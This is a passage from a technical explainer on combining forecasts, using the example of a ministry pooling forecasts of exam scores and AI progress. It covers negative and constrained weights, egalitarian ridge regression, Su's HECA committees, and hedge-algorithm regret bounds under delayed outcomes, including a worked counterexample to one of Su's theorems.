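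At a correlation of 0.5, the company's forecast is on average 6 points too high when the panel's is 10 points too high, so giving the company some weight brings the combined forecast closer to the outcome. The company's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which here is 10/12, or 0.83. A company that copied the panel's forecast and added random noise would have exactly this correlation. Its forecast would contain no information about the panel's error, so the ministry should ignore it.

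Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain negative weights in this way and add that they can be optimal even for uncorrelated errors, if the ministry expects both forecasters to be biased in the same direction. Suppose the panel is 10 points too high on average and the company 20 points too high, and their errors vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 5. The sum-to-one regression then tends toward weights of 1.5 and −0.5, which reduce the bias to 5 points and the mean squared error to 87.5. If the bias is stable, subtracting a constant works much better than using negative weights. Subtracting the equal-weight average's bias of 15 points would reduce its mean squared error to 12.5.

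Negative weights are also awkward in practice. If the company's weight is −0.29 and it raises its forecast by 10 points, the ministry's forecast falls by 2.9 points.

### What estimation adds to the error

All these figures assume that the ministry knows the standard deviations and the correlation. In practice it would have to estimate them, and when the correlation is high, the weights are very sensitive to errors in the estimates. If the true correlation is 0.9 but the ministry estimates 0.8, the panel's weight comes out as 0.92 instead of 1.29. If it estimates 0.95, the weight is 1.88, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 10.4 points, which is worse than using the panel alone. If a few unlucky rounds made the panel look like the forecaster with the standard deviation of 12, the weights would be reversed, and the combined error would have a standard deviation of 12.9 points,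 which is worse than using either forecaster alone.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out how much such mistakes cost on average. An error in the weight moves the combined forecast by that error multiplied by the gap between the two forecasts. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the new forecasts, the variance of the combined error rises by

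(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the gap between the forecasts).

With a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the two forecasts has a variance of 124. The best weights have an error variance of 87.1 and equal weights have 91, a difference of only 3.9. Estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.2 adds 0.04 × 124 = 5.0 to the error variance, so the estimated weights do worse than equal weights.

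The proof that the combination is unbiased can also fail when the weights are estimated. If the panel's estimated weight tends to be high in rounds when its forecast is above the company's, the combination will be too high on average, even though both forecasters are unbiased. Claeskens and colleagues show that adding a constant to the combination can correct this bias.

Estimating the weights increases the error variance more when there are more forecasters. Elliott puts the increase at roughly (*m* − 1)/*T* of the error variance for *m* forecasters and *T* rounds. This approximation is for long records, and the increase is larger in short ones. If the errors are unbiased, normally distributed and independent from round to round, the standard regression formula gives an increase of (*m* − 1)/(*T* − *m*).

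| Increase in mean squared error | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 35 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters | 33% | 13% | 3% |
| Four forecasters | 300% | 50% | 10% |

With four forecasters and five rounds, estimating the weights would quadruple the mean squared error, so a typical error of 9 points would become 18. In the example with the panel and the company, the formula implies that estimated weights would need 25 rounds to beat equal weights at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, they would need only 8 rounds, because equal weights do worse, but they would need 45 to beat the panel's forecast alone. The negative weight is therefore worth estimating only with a long record.

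Claeskens and colleagues found losses in accuracy of a similar size in a simulation with 30 observations, repeated a million times. When the two forecasts were about equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights gave an error variance 3 to 4 percent higher than equal weights did. When one forecast was much more accurate, the estimated weights reduced the variance by up to about 15 percent. A simpler rule, which ignores the correlation and weights each forecaster by the inverse of its error variance, kept most of that reduction and lost almost nothing when the forecasts were about equally accurate. In the ministry's example, this rule gives weights of 0.59 and 0.41, which at a correlation of 0.5 achieve about three quarters of the possible improvement over equal weights.

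Real forecasts show the same pattern. Elliott took forecasts of US economic growth from a survey of professional forecasters and formed 9,015 groups of three. He used the first two thirds of each group's record to estimate the weights. The estimated weights beat the average on those rounds, as they had to, because they were fitted to them. On the remaining third, the average did better in more than half of the groups. The forecasters had similar error variances, and their errors were strongly correlated. Only one of 1,229 pairs had negatively correlated errors.

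Waiting for more rounds may not solve the problem. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that the economist Allan Timmermann traced unstable weights to changes in the data over time, which are also a reason to combine forecasts. A record long enough to give precise weights may include years when different forecasters were better.

### Forbidding or limiting negative weights

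Forecasters often deal with unstable weights by forbidding negative ones. Since the weights must also sum to one, this restricts them to the simplex. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the rule gives the panel a weight of one and the company zero. The standard deviation of the combined error rises only from 9.9 to 10 points, and the ministry avoids the standard deviation of 10.4 that would have resulted from overestimating the correlation. If the ministry ranked the forecasters wrongly, the standard deviation would be 12 instead of 12.9, so the rule only partly limits the damage from that mistake.

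The rule can do more harm when a negative weight is best and the record is long enough to estimate it. In one of Radchenko and colleagues' simulations, the best weight was −0.29 and they had 30 observations. Raising negative estimates to zero almost eliminated the variance of the estimated weight but left it about 0.29 too high, and the forecasts were worse than with the original estimates. The best cutoff was −0.26, close to the best weight, which a real user wouldn't know.

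A compromise is to limit the *total absolute weight*, the sum of the weights after dropping any minus signs. On the simplex this sum is one. Weights of 1.29 and −0.29 have a total absolute weight of 1.57. A limit of 1.3 would give the ministry weights of 1.15 and −0.15, which would achieve most of the possible gain over using the panel alone. With a limit of 2, no weight can fall below −0.5.

Radchenko and colleagues tested these rules on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which Su also used. They had a strong reason to allow negative weights, because actual growth was outside the range of the one-year-ahead forecasts in 83 percent of the periods, and no average without negative weights could have matched it. They scored the combinations on 16 quarters, re-estimating the weights as the record grew. The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by that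 of equal weights, so numbers below one are improvements.

| | Growth, 1 year ahead | Growth, 2 years | Unemployment, 1 year | Unemployment, 2 years | Inflation, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to one, no other limit | 0.87 | 5.34 | 1.07 | 4.63 | 8.96 | 3.81 |
| No negative weights | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Limit on total absolute weight | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

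Without a limit, some weights for two-year growth forecasts went below −30 and others above 25, and the combination had more than five times the mean squared error of the simple average. Forbidding negative weights beat equal weights in all six cases. Limiting total absolute weight was clearly better than forbidding negative weights only for unemployment. For inflation, neither method's advantage over equal weights was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

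Sixteen quarters is also less evidence than it seems, because the forecasts overlap. Radchenko and colleagues chose the limit by estimating weights on the earlier part of the record and checking which limit worked best on the later part. With five rounds, the ministry would have almost no data for that check, so it would have to choose a limit by judgment.

### Comparing the constraints

Zou and colleagues made the broadest theoretical comparison of these rules. They considered five sets of weights: unrestricted weights, weights that sum to one, weights between zero and one with any total, nonnegative weights that sum to one (the simplex), and weights whose squares sum to one. They combined these sets with several ways of choosing the weights, including regression and rules based on past performance.

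Zou and colleagues' main result is a tradeoff between bias and variance. Looser constraints generally produce less bias because they are more likely to allow weights close to the best ones, but they also let the estimates vary more. Zou and colleagues find no upper limit on the expected squared error for free weights or for weights that only have to sum to one, since one weight can be enormous as long as another offsets it. There is a limit on the simplex, where the weights must also be nonnegative. These are worst cases, and a rule with a better worst case can still have a larger error on ordinary data.

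Their simulations include examples of both. Each of the 16 scenarios had 10,000 observations, and each forecasting model used only a few of the variables that could affect the outcome. Two of the scenarios show how much the ranking can change.

| Mean squared error on new data | Free weights | Sum to one | Between zero and one, any total | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed data, models with separate variables | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 |
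| Data with extreme values, models with shared variables | 483 | 397 | 22.6 | 28.7 |

In the first scenario, each model captured a different part of the outcome. The best combination was closer to a sum of the forecasts than to an average, so simplex weights did badly. In the second, extreme values and overlapping models made loose weights erratic, and forbidding negative weights reduced the error by more than 90 percent. Free weights beat simplex weights in 12 of the 16 scenarios but did much worse in the four that combined extreme values with overlapping models. Weights between zero and one with any total were the most reliable of the four types in the table and never far behind the best.

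The ministry's situation is more like the second scenario, because its forecasters all try to predict the whole exam score rather than separate parts of it, and they probably rely on much of the same public information. But the second scenario had 10,000 observations. The ministry has only five rounds, so chance could make the weights erratic even without any extreme values.

Zou and colleagues recommend choosing the constraint to suit the purpose. Unconstrained weights are best for describing the past. Tighter constraints often improve forecasts of new outcomes because they reduce variance. Unless the regression includes a constant, the weights must sum to one for unbiased forecasts to produce an unbiased combination. Forbidding negative weights helps narrow a large pool because it gives many forecasters a weight of exactly zero. In the simulations, regression on the simplex dropped 40 to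 89 percent of the models.

That last property is risky with a short record. A forecaster who was unlucky in two of five rounds could get a weight of zero, and the simplex constraint doesn't prevent the regression from giving all the weight to one lucky forecaster. The ministry could guard against both by also penalizing weights that are far from equal, as Su does when forming committees.

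## Forming committees that stay close to equal weights

Penalizing unequal weights makes sense because equal weights are so hard to beat in practice. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Equal weights are only one of the many sets of weights that sum to one, so in theory the best set can't have a larger expected squared error. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tried trimmed means, performance-based weights, regression weights and other schemes on the European Central Bank's survey, and few beat the equal-weight average for growth or unemployment. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) also reports striking success for simple averages in forecasting how much asset prices fluctuate. But Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2015), in *Optimal combination of survey forecasts*, computed weights that minimize the mean squared error for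 the same European survey and concluded that this was a viable strategy.

### When equal weights are best

Estimating weights adds error, which may outweigh the gain from using the best weights. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, measured how large that gain could be. They drew random correlations between forecasters' errors, gave every forecaster the same error variance, and kept only cases where no correlation or best weight was negative. In the vast majority of these cases, equal weights raised the mean squared error by less than 5 percent compared with the best weights. With seven forecasters and 100 rounds of data, nearly all the possible gains were smaller than the expected loss from estimation.

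The gain is zero if all forecasters have the same error variance and every pair has the same correlation, because then no forecaster deserves more weight than another. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact condition is broader: every row of the covariance matrix must have the same sum, as described in the previous section. Suppose a pool has two AI companies and two expert panels, all with the same error variance. The correlation is 0.8 between the companies' errors, 0.8 between the panels' errors, and 0.4 between any company's errors and any panel's. Each forecaster then has a correlation of 0.8 with one other forecaster and 0.4 with the remaining two, so the row sums are equal and equal weights are still best.

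### The euro-area panel

Su's data seem to come close to this condition. They cover 21 experts over the 35 quarters from the start of 2012 to the third quarter of 2020. The forecasts are officially one year ahead, but the experts make them six to eight months before the outcome appears. The experts' errors all have variances between 7.9 and 8.9, and the correlations between them are centered on 0.995.

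Such similar forecasts make regression weights very unstable. Su measures this with the *condition number*, which is the most a matrix can stretch a unit vector divided by the least it can. In a regression on forecasts, a high condition number means that some large changes in the weights hardly affect the combined forecast. For example, if two experts always give nearly the same number, moving weight from one to the other makes almost no difference, so past outcomes are little help in choosing between them. The panel's condition number is 31,112, while a textbook Su cites associates values of 30 to 100 with moderate to strong relations among the variables.

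The pandemic explains much of this similarity. The equal-weight average's squared errors add up to 299 for the first three quarters of 2020, but to only 5.8 for the previous 15 quarters. All the experts missed the collapse in growth, and that shared error dominates their variances and correlations. Their errors in normal times were probably less alike than 0.995 suggests. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could likewise dominate a record of AI forecasts and hide real differences in skill.

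### Egalitarian ridge regression

Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, proposed a compromise between estimated and equal weights. Ordinary ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, which shrinks them toward zero. Diebold and Shin's *egalitarian ridge regression* shrinks them toward equality instead. For M forecasters, it finds the weights that minimize

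(sum of squared combined errors) + λ × (sum of (weight − 1/M)² over all forecasters).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the method is the free-weight regression from the previous section. As λ grows, the weights approach 1/M.

Diebold and Shin tried it on 23 forecasters from the European survey, using growth outcomes from late 2000 to 2016. Even when they picked λ with hindsight, the best value was the largest they tried, which reproduced the equal-weight average and its root mean squared error of 1.50 percentage points. They did better by first discarding most of the forecasters, which left about three on average, and then averaging the rest. This reduced the error to 1.40, as low as the best individual forecaster's. But they also chose the penalty for this method with hindsight, and the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

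Elliott and Liao give a theoretical reason for discarding some forecasters. They looked for the correlations that make equal weights perform worst, again assuming equally variable errors and no negative correlations or weights. In that worst case, the best combination is a simple average of only some of the forecasters. They then simulated a search for the best subset using 100 rounds of data. When averaging two of the eight forecasters was ideal, the search had a mean squared error of 1.53, against 1.74 for averaging all eight. When averaging seven was ideal, the search did slightly worse than the full average, with an error of 1.21 against 1.16.

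### One committee of each size

Diebold and Shin wanted to select forecasters and shrink their weights in a single step, but they left this to future work because the calculation was too difficult. The penalty depends on how many forecasters have a nonzero weight, so it jumps whenever one enters or leaves. Su avoids the jump by fixing the number of members in advance. For a committee of size *c*, Su finds the weights that minimize

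(sum of squared combined errors over the last 16 quarters) + λ × (sum of (weight − 1/*c*)² over the members),

subject to three conditions:

- Every weight is between zero and one.
- The weights sum to one.
- Exactly *c* forecasters have a nonzero weight.

Su repeats this for every size from 1 to 21, which gives 21 committees. Each contributes one forecast to the second stage of HECA.

The penalty is especially useful here because the largest committee has 21 weights to estimate from only 16 outcomes. Without the penalty or the limits on each weight, infinitely many sets of weights would normally fit all 16 outcomes perfectly. With a positive λ, each choice of members has exactly one best set of weights.

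When the weights sum to one, penalizing their distance from equal weights gives the same result as penalizing their distance from zero, as Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020) observe in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*. The penalty is therefore the same as adding λ to each forecaster's sum of squared errors while leaving the products of different forecasters' errors unchanged. This treats every forecaster as somewhat noisier than its record suggests, with the extra noise independent across forecasters. Equal weights reduce that independent noise the most, so a larger λ makes the weights more equal.

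Choosing the members is the hard part. A pool of M forecasters has 2ᴹ − 1 possible committees, because each forecaster is either in or out and at least one must be included. With 21 experts, there are 2,097,151 committees. Su also tries 200 values of λ, so checking every committee at each value would take more than 400 million regressions each quarter.

Su instead writes the problem as a *mixed-integer program*, an optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each forecaster has a weight and a switch that is either 0 or 1. The weight must be zero if the switch is 0 and positive if it is 1. The switches must add up to *c*. The commercial solver Gurobi then finds the best combination of switches and weights. Such solvers save time by ruling out large groups of committees without calculating the weights for each one. The ministry wouldn't need one, since its four forecasters can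 form only 15 committees, and even ten could form only 1,023.

### An example with three forecasters

Suppose forecasters A, B and C have made the following errors on an exam score, in percentage points. The numbers are invented.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | −3 | −5 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sum of squared errors | 55 | 75 | 94 |

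The three forecasters can form seven committees: three with one member, three pairs and one trio. The trio's weights change with λ as follows.

| λ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Sum of squared combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 55.0 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 58.3 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 61.4 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 63.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 63.9 |

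Without a penalty, A gets nearly all the weight and C's weight is negligible. Su's program requires C's weight to be positive, but it can be as small as the smallest positive number the computer can represent, about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. C gets a meaningful weight once λ is above about 10. The fit to past data gets only slightly worse as λ rises, because the forecasters' records are similar.

In return, the weights become more stable. Without round 3, A's weight would have been 0.50 instead of 0.95 at λ = 0, and 0.35 instead of 0.43 at λ = 60.

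With λ = 60, the best committee of one is A, and the best pair is A and B with weights of 0.57 and 0.43. If A, B and C next forecast 70, 76 and 64, the committees of one, two and three forecast 70, 72.6 and 70.7. The ministry would pass these three committee forecasts on to the second stage.

### Choosing the penalty and the window

The right size for λ depends on the forecasts' units. Su's values run from 0.01 to 2.00, which suits growth-rate forecasts, which usually differ by a fraction of a percentage point. In the example above, λ = 2 would reduce A's weight only from 0.95 to 0.88. A ministry that used Su's values for exam scores would therefore get little shrinkage.

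For a pair of forecasters, the effect of λ has a simple formula. Let D be the sum of the squared gaps between their forecasts over the window. As long as neither weight reaches zero, the penalty multiplies the weights' distance from 0.5 by

D / (D + 2λ).

For A and B, D is 22, so λ = 60 reduces the distance to 15 percent of what it was.

Each quarter, Su chooses λ separately for every committee size, taking the value that would have given the smallest squared error in a single recent quarter, which is very little evidence. As λ rises, a given pair's forecast moves steadily from the fitted combination toward the plain average, so if the outcome does not lie between the two, the method picks either the smallest or the largest λ available. That probably happens often, since Radchenko and colleagues found that growth usually fell outside the range of the experts' forecasts. Su could test λ on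 more quarters, but this would leave fewer for estimating the weights.

Feng and colleagues calculate the amount of shrinkage with a formula instead of searching a list of values. They estimate the best weights on one part of the record, then use a later part to work out how far to move them toward equality. In their forecasts of US stock returns, the weights moved almost all the way to equality one month ahead, and less far at longer horizons. This method also requires a record long enough to split in two.

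The best window length is uncertain too. Diebold and Shin tested 16 window lengths for a method that forecasts with the simple average of up to six forecasters, choosing the group whose average did best over the window. The root mean squared error was 1.36 with a window of two quarters, 1.44 with 20 and 1.48 with 40. Picking the two-quarter window required hindsight, but choosing the window each quarter from past results still gave 1.38. Simple averages have no weights to estimate, so these results don't show that Su's regression would work with two quarters of data.

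Su used a 16-quarter window, so the first combined forecast came in 2016, more than four years into the data. With yearly rounds, the ministry would have to wait more than 16 years. It could instead start with equal weights and let the window grow, as Diebold and Shin did. They began with five quarters and used all the available data until they had 20.

The ministry should also fix λ before seeing the results, since five rounds are too few to estimate it. Suppose the squared gap between two forecasters averages 25 and the ministry sets λ at 250. After five rounds D is 125, and the weights are only 20 percent as far from equality as they would be without the penalty. After 20 rounds D is 500, and they are 50 percent as far. A fixed λ keeps the weights nearly equal at first and lets the record matter more as it grows. Choosing 250 is a judgment about how much to trust a short record.

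The ministry should also add the exact equal-weight average as a committee. Su argues that the committee of all the experts should do at least as well as equal weights. This is true for the data used to fit the weights, but not necessarily for new outcomes.

### Simpler committees

A *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest. The *median* is the middle forecast, or the average of the middle two. Neither needs a track record. With the ministry's original forecasts of 82, 78, 64 and 72, both methods give 75, which is slightly further from an outcome of 70 than the equal-weight average of 74. But both methods limit the effect of a mistaken entry. If the first company accidentally submitted 8.2 instead of 82, the average would fall to 55.6, but the median would fall only to 68.

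Wang and colleagues find little agreement on whether the mean or the median is more accurate, and they report that trimmed means are appealing when forecasts vary widely. But an unusual forecast may reflect information that other forecasters don't have, such as an AI company's unreleased test results. If the outcome is above or below all the forecasts, trimming removes the closest forecast along with the farthest.

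Another option is to average the forecasters with the best individual records. Diebold and Shin averaged the three or four who had done best over the previous 20 quarters and got a root mean squared error of 1.41, almost as low as with their more complicated method. They again used hindsight to choose the number of forecasters, and this approach requires a track record.

If the forecasters have no track record, the ministry could group them by type and give each group the same total weight. Suppose there are three AI companies and one expert panel, each with an error variance of 100. The errors have a correlation of 0.8 between any two companies and 0.4 between any company and the panel. With equal weights on all four, the combined forecast has an error variance of 70. Giving half the weight to the panel and a sixth to each company reduces this to 66.7, close to the minimum of 66.2. Equal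 weighting counts the companies' shared errors three times, and grouping mostly corrects this.

Grouping can also do worse than equal weights if the smaller group is less accurate. If the panel's error variance were 200 and the correlations stayed the same, equal weights would give a variance of 82 and the group weights 100. The ministry could therefore start with the group weights and adjust them as outcomes arrive. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), none of whom is HECA's author, use a similar penalty in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*. It pulls weights toward any starting weights the user chooses. It doesn't require the forecasters to have answered the same past rounds, so it could suit AI forecasts, where few forecasters have done so.

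## Updating the committees' weights with the hedge algorithm

The first stage of HECA gives the ministry one forecast from each committee, and the hedge algorithm combines these into a single number. Proven bounds limit how far the combination can fall behind the best committee, but they are weak over the few rounds available for AI forecasts. Su's version of the algorithm also has a flaw that the ministry would need to correct.

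### One update, step by step

Suppose each outcome arrives before the next forecast is due. With M committees, the ministry would take these steps:

1. Give every committee a weight of 1/M, and guess B, the largest loss that any committee will have.
2. Issue the weighted average of the committees' forecasts.
3. Observe the outcome and calculate each committee's loss.
4. Multiply each committee's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is the *learning rate*.
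5. Divide the weights by their total, so that they sum to one again.
6. If any loss was larger than B, raise B to that loss. Set η for the next round and return to step 2.

Su sets η to (2/B)√(ln M / t) in round t. Dividing by B means the units of the forecasts don't matter. Because η falls as t grows, later outcomes change the weights less.

For example, suppose three committees forecast the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon and miss by about 0.07, 0.2 and 0.4. An error of 0.4 means the forecast time horizon was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the ministry has set B at 0.25, the first learning rate is (2/0.25)√(ln 3), or 8.39.

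| Committee | Old weight | Loss | exp(−η × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Two members | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Three members | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

Only the differences between losses affect the weights. If every loss had been 0.1 higher, all three factors would have shrunk in the same proportion, and rescaling would have given the same weights. No committee's weight reaches zero, so a committee that starts badly can recover. A learning rate of zero would keep the weights equal, while a very high one would give nearly all the weight to the committee with the lowest total loss so far, a method called follow-the-leader.

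### A gap in Su's proof

Su's theorem states that if the ministry guesses B correctly, its average regret after T rounds is at most

3B√(ln M / T).

A wrong guess of the largest loss weakens this bound. The 3 in the bound becomes 9 if the largest loss is four times the guess, and 12 if the guess is four times the largest loss.

The proof tracks the distance between the current weights and a set of weights that puts everything on the best committee. This distance is −ln(the best committee's weight), so it starts at ln M and approaches zero as the committee's weight approaches one. Su shows that the combination's extra loss in a round, compared with the best committee's, is at most

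(fall in the distance) / η + ηB²/2.

Over many rounds, the distance can't fall by more than its starting value. The best committee therefore can't keep beating the combination by a wide margin, because it would soon hold nearly all the weight. Adding up the changes in distance over all the rounds gives the bound.

The argument works if η is constant, but Su's η decreases over time. To add up the rounds, Su replaces every η with the last and smallest one. This would be safe if the distance fell in every round, but it rises when early outcomes favor other committees. Dividing those rises by a smaller η overstates how much of the extra loss they offset.

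The problem affects the forecasts as well as the proof, because Su's update gives early losses more influence than later ones. Suppose one committee loses 0.16 and then 0.005, while another loses 0.005 and then 0.16. Their total losses are equal, but with learning rates of 8.39 in the first round and 5.93 in the second, the committee with the larger loss in the second round ends up with 46 percent more weight.

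A longer example contradicts the theorem. One committee always forecasts 1 and another always forecasts 0. The outcome is 1 for 100 rounds and then 0 for 300 rounds, so the committee that forecasts 0 is better overall, with an average loss of 0.25. The largest loss is 1, and the ministry guesses this correctly. According to Su's theorem, the average regret should be at most 0.125. But Su's algorithm has an average loss of about 0.63, which is a regret of 0.38. In the first 100 rounds, the algorithm builds up odds of several million to one in favor of the committee that forecasts 1. The learning rate is lower by the time the outcomes change, so the algorithm needs more than 250 further rounds to undo these odds.

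Computer scientists had already found this weakness in similar algorithms. *Scale-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016) proves that for an update of this kind with a falling rate, there are losses that keep the average regret at one sixth or more, however long the record. Fang, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging*, repair the method by pulling the weights slightly back toward their starting values every round. For hedge, this is the same as recalculating every weight from the committee's total loss so far:

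weight in round t = exp(−ηₜ × total loss before round t), rescaled so that the weights sum to one.

All past losses then count equally, whatever order they came in. In the example with 400 rounds, this correction reduces the average loss from 0.63 to about 0.23, which is lower than the best committee's. The ministry should follow *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026), which also defines hedge using total losses and uses the round-by-round shortcut only when the learning rate is constant.

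### How many rounds the guarantees need

Fang and colleagues prove that, with Su's learning rate and weights based on total losses, the average regret is at most B√(ln M / T), provided that the ministry knows B in advance and outcomes arrive on time. This bound is a third of the one in Su's theorem. If the ministry also knows how many rounds there will be, it can choose the best constant learning rate for that number. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006), a standard textbook, proves a bound of B√(ln M / 2T) for this case and explains that this bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the loss.

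Squared error allows a much stronger guarantee. If the ministry keeps η fixed at 1/(2B) and no committee's loss exceeds B, the curve of exp(−η × squared error) bends downward across the range of the committees' forecasts. The factor for the ministry's combined forecast is therefore at least as large as the weighted average of the committees' factors. That average is the share of the total weight that remains after step 4, before the ministry rescales.

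Without any rescaling, then, the weight remaining after T rounds is at most exp(−η × the combination's total loss). It must also be at least as large as the best committee's own part, which is (1/M) × exp(−η × that committee's total loss). Taking logarithms gives

combination's total loss ≤ best committee's total loss + 2B ln M.

The extra loss never exceeds 2B ln M, however long the ministry continues, so the average regret is at most 2B(ln M)/T. For five committees, the bounds compare as follows.

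| Method | Average regret is at most | Rounds until the bound is below B | Rounds until it is below 0.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su's theorem, as stated | 3B√(ln M / T) | 15 | 1,449 |
| Falling rate, using total losses | B√(ln M / T) | 2 | 161 |
| Constant rate, number of rounds known | B√(ln M / 2T) | 1 | 81 |
| Constant rate of 1/(2B), squared error only | 2B(ln M)/T | 4 | 33 |

A bound above B is useless, because losses between zero and B can't produce a regret larger than B. Su's theorem would therefore have been useless for the first 14 rounds even if it had been correct. The constant rate for squared error is the best choice for the ministry, but at one round a year, the 33 rounds would still take 33 years. After five rounds, the bound is 0.64B. If B is 400, the squared error from missing an exam score by 20 points, the combination's mean squared error could be up to 258 above that of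 the best committee.

These are worst cases, and actual regret can be far smaller. In Su's test on euro-area growth, the formula gives a bound of more than 300 for the 16 quarters because losses during the pandemic were so large, but HECA's average regret was 0.46. The bound was therefore almost useless for predicting how well the method would do. We also can't infer from one dataset that regret will be equally low for AI forecasts.

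Stronger assumptions don't help much when the record is short. Ballarin and colleagues consider the case where losses are independent from round to round and one committee has a lower expected loss than all the others. If the gap to the next best is 0.1B, the expected total regret with five committees stays below about 330B, however many rounds there are. But this guarantees an average expected regret below 0.1B per round only after about 3,300 rounds, so the worst-case bounds are more useful here.

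The constant rate is also more cautious at first, which suits the ministry's short record. With B at 0.25, it equals 2, while Su's rate starts at 8.39 and only drops below 2 in round 18. A rate of 2 would have given the three committees in the first example weights of 0.38, 0.35 and 0.28 instead of 0.50, 0.37 and 0.14.

### Choosing the largest loss

Every guarantee in the table depends on B, which is hard to guess for AI because progress can jump. Su raises B after a loss exceeds it, but only after using that loss to update the weights. Suppose a sudden advance makes the three committees miss the logarithm of the time horizon by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 in the first round. Their losses are 1.0, 1.44 and 2.25, far above the guess of 0.25 for B. At a learning rate of 8.39, the first committee would get 98 percent of the weight, even though its forecast was off by a factor of 2.7. If the ministry raised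 B to 2.25 before updating, the weights would be 0.51, 0.34 and 0.16.

The ministry could avoid guessing B by using *AdaHedge*, a version of hedge that sets its own learning rate. It starts with equal weights. After each round, it calculates a penalty that is larger when the committees' losses differ more, then sets the next learning rate to ln M divided by the sum of the penalties so far. In the first round, the penalty is the average loss minus the smallest loss. For losses of 0.005, 0.04 and 0.16, that is 0.063, so the next learning rate is 17.3. The weights become 0.62, 0.34 and 0.04, which are further from equal than Su's.

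AdaHedge also has a guarantee. Let S be the largest gap between the best and worst committee's losses in any round. Ballarin and colleagues cite S√(T ln M) + S(4/3 × ln M + 2) as a bound on total regret. With five committees, the bound on average regret per round falls below 0.1S after 237 rounds. If the committees all miss by similar amounts, S can be much smaller than B, and this bound may then be better than the one for a constant rate. In forecasts of US economic growth, Ballarin and colleagues found that AdaHedge and follow-the-leader had substantially lower errors than conventional combinations. But they had built the neural networks they were combining, and could create as many as they wanted.

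With only a few rounds, the ministry would probably do better to fix a generous B in advance. If B is twice as large as necessary, the weights change half as fast and the guarantee is half as strong. But if B is too small, the guarantee fails if a loss exceeds B, and one surprising outcome can move most of the weight to a committee that was merely lucky.

### When outcomes arrive late

In Su's data, the outcome of one round is still unknown when the next forecast is due, so Su's algorithm takes the weights from two rounds earlier and updates them with the losses from that round. For example, the weights for round 7 are based on those for round 5, which are based on those for round 3. Odd-numbered rounds never use outcomes from even-numbered rounds, or vice versa, so the algorithm is in effect two separate learners, each with half the record.

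Delay weakens the guarantee because each learner can add its own regret. With the constant rate for squared error, each learner can lose up to 2B ln M more than the best committee, so two learners can together lose up to 4B ln M more. Five committees would need 65 rounds instead of 33 to guarantee an average regret below 0.1B. With the falling rate and total losses, they would need 322 rounds instead of 161.

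Suppose the ministry collects one-year forecasts of AI progress every quarter. The outcome of a forecast made in March 2027 arrives in March 2028, after the ministry has issued forecasts in June, September and December. It would therefore need four learners, one for each of the four months, and the guarantee would take 129 rounds, or 32 years. Collecting one-year forecasts once a year would take 33 years, so collecting them quarterly hardly helps, because each learner still gets only one outcome a year. One-quarter forecasts would need just one learner and would reach 33 rounds in a little over eight years.

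Publication delays can add another learner. If the ministry issues its March 2028 forecast before the March 2028 outcome is available, it needs five learners and 161 rounds. Su suggests waiting for the latest outcome before announcing the combined forecast, which reduces the number of learners from two to one in the euro-area data. If the ministry settles each year's outcome on February 14, it could likewise collect new forecasts in January and combine them after that date.

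Another solution is to use one learner and update its weights whenever an outcome arrives. The practical advantage is that every forecast draws on all the known outcomes. After 20 quarterly rounds of one-year forecasts, the ministry would have 17 outcomes available for the next forecast, while a separate learner would have only five. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* cites Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) and Joulani and colleagues (2013) for the result that a single learner keeps the same kind of regret guarantee under a fixed delay. The number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to the delay, so the guarantee is not clearly better than with separate learners.

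But a single learner can overreact. One-year forecasts made every quarter cover overlapping periods, so the learner could cut the same committees' weights four times for what is really one mistake. The ministry could compensate by dividing the learning rate by four.

Delay also causes a problem when a committee's members change. HECA chooses each committee's members again every round, so the best pair in March 2028 may differ from the best pair in March 2027. The loss that arrives in March 2028 comes from the old pair's forecast but changes the new pair's weight. The regret guarantee still holds, because it only compares the combination's losses with those of the series of pairs. But past losses predict future losses poorly if the membership changes often. The committee that includes everyone changes members only when the pool changes, and a strong penalty for unequal weights also keeps its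 members' weights stable.

### Protecting the equal-weight average

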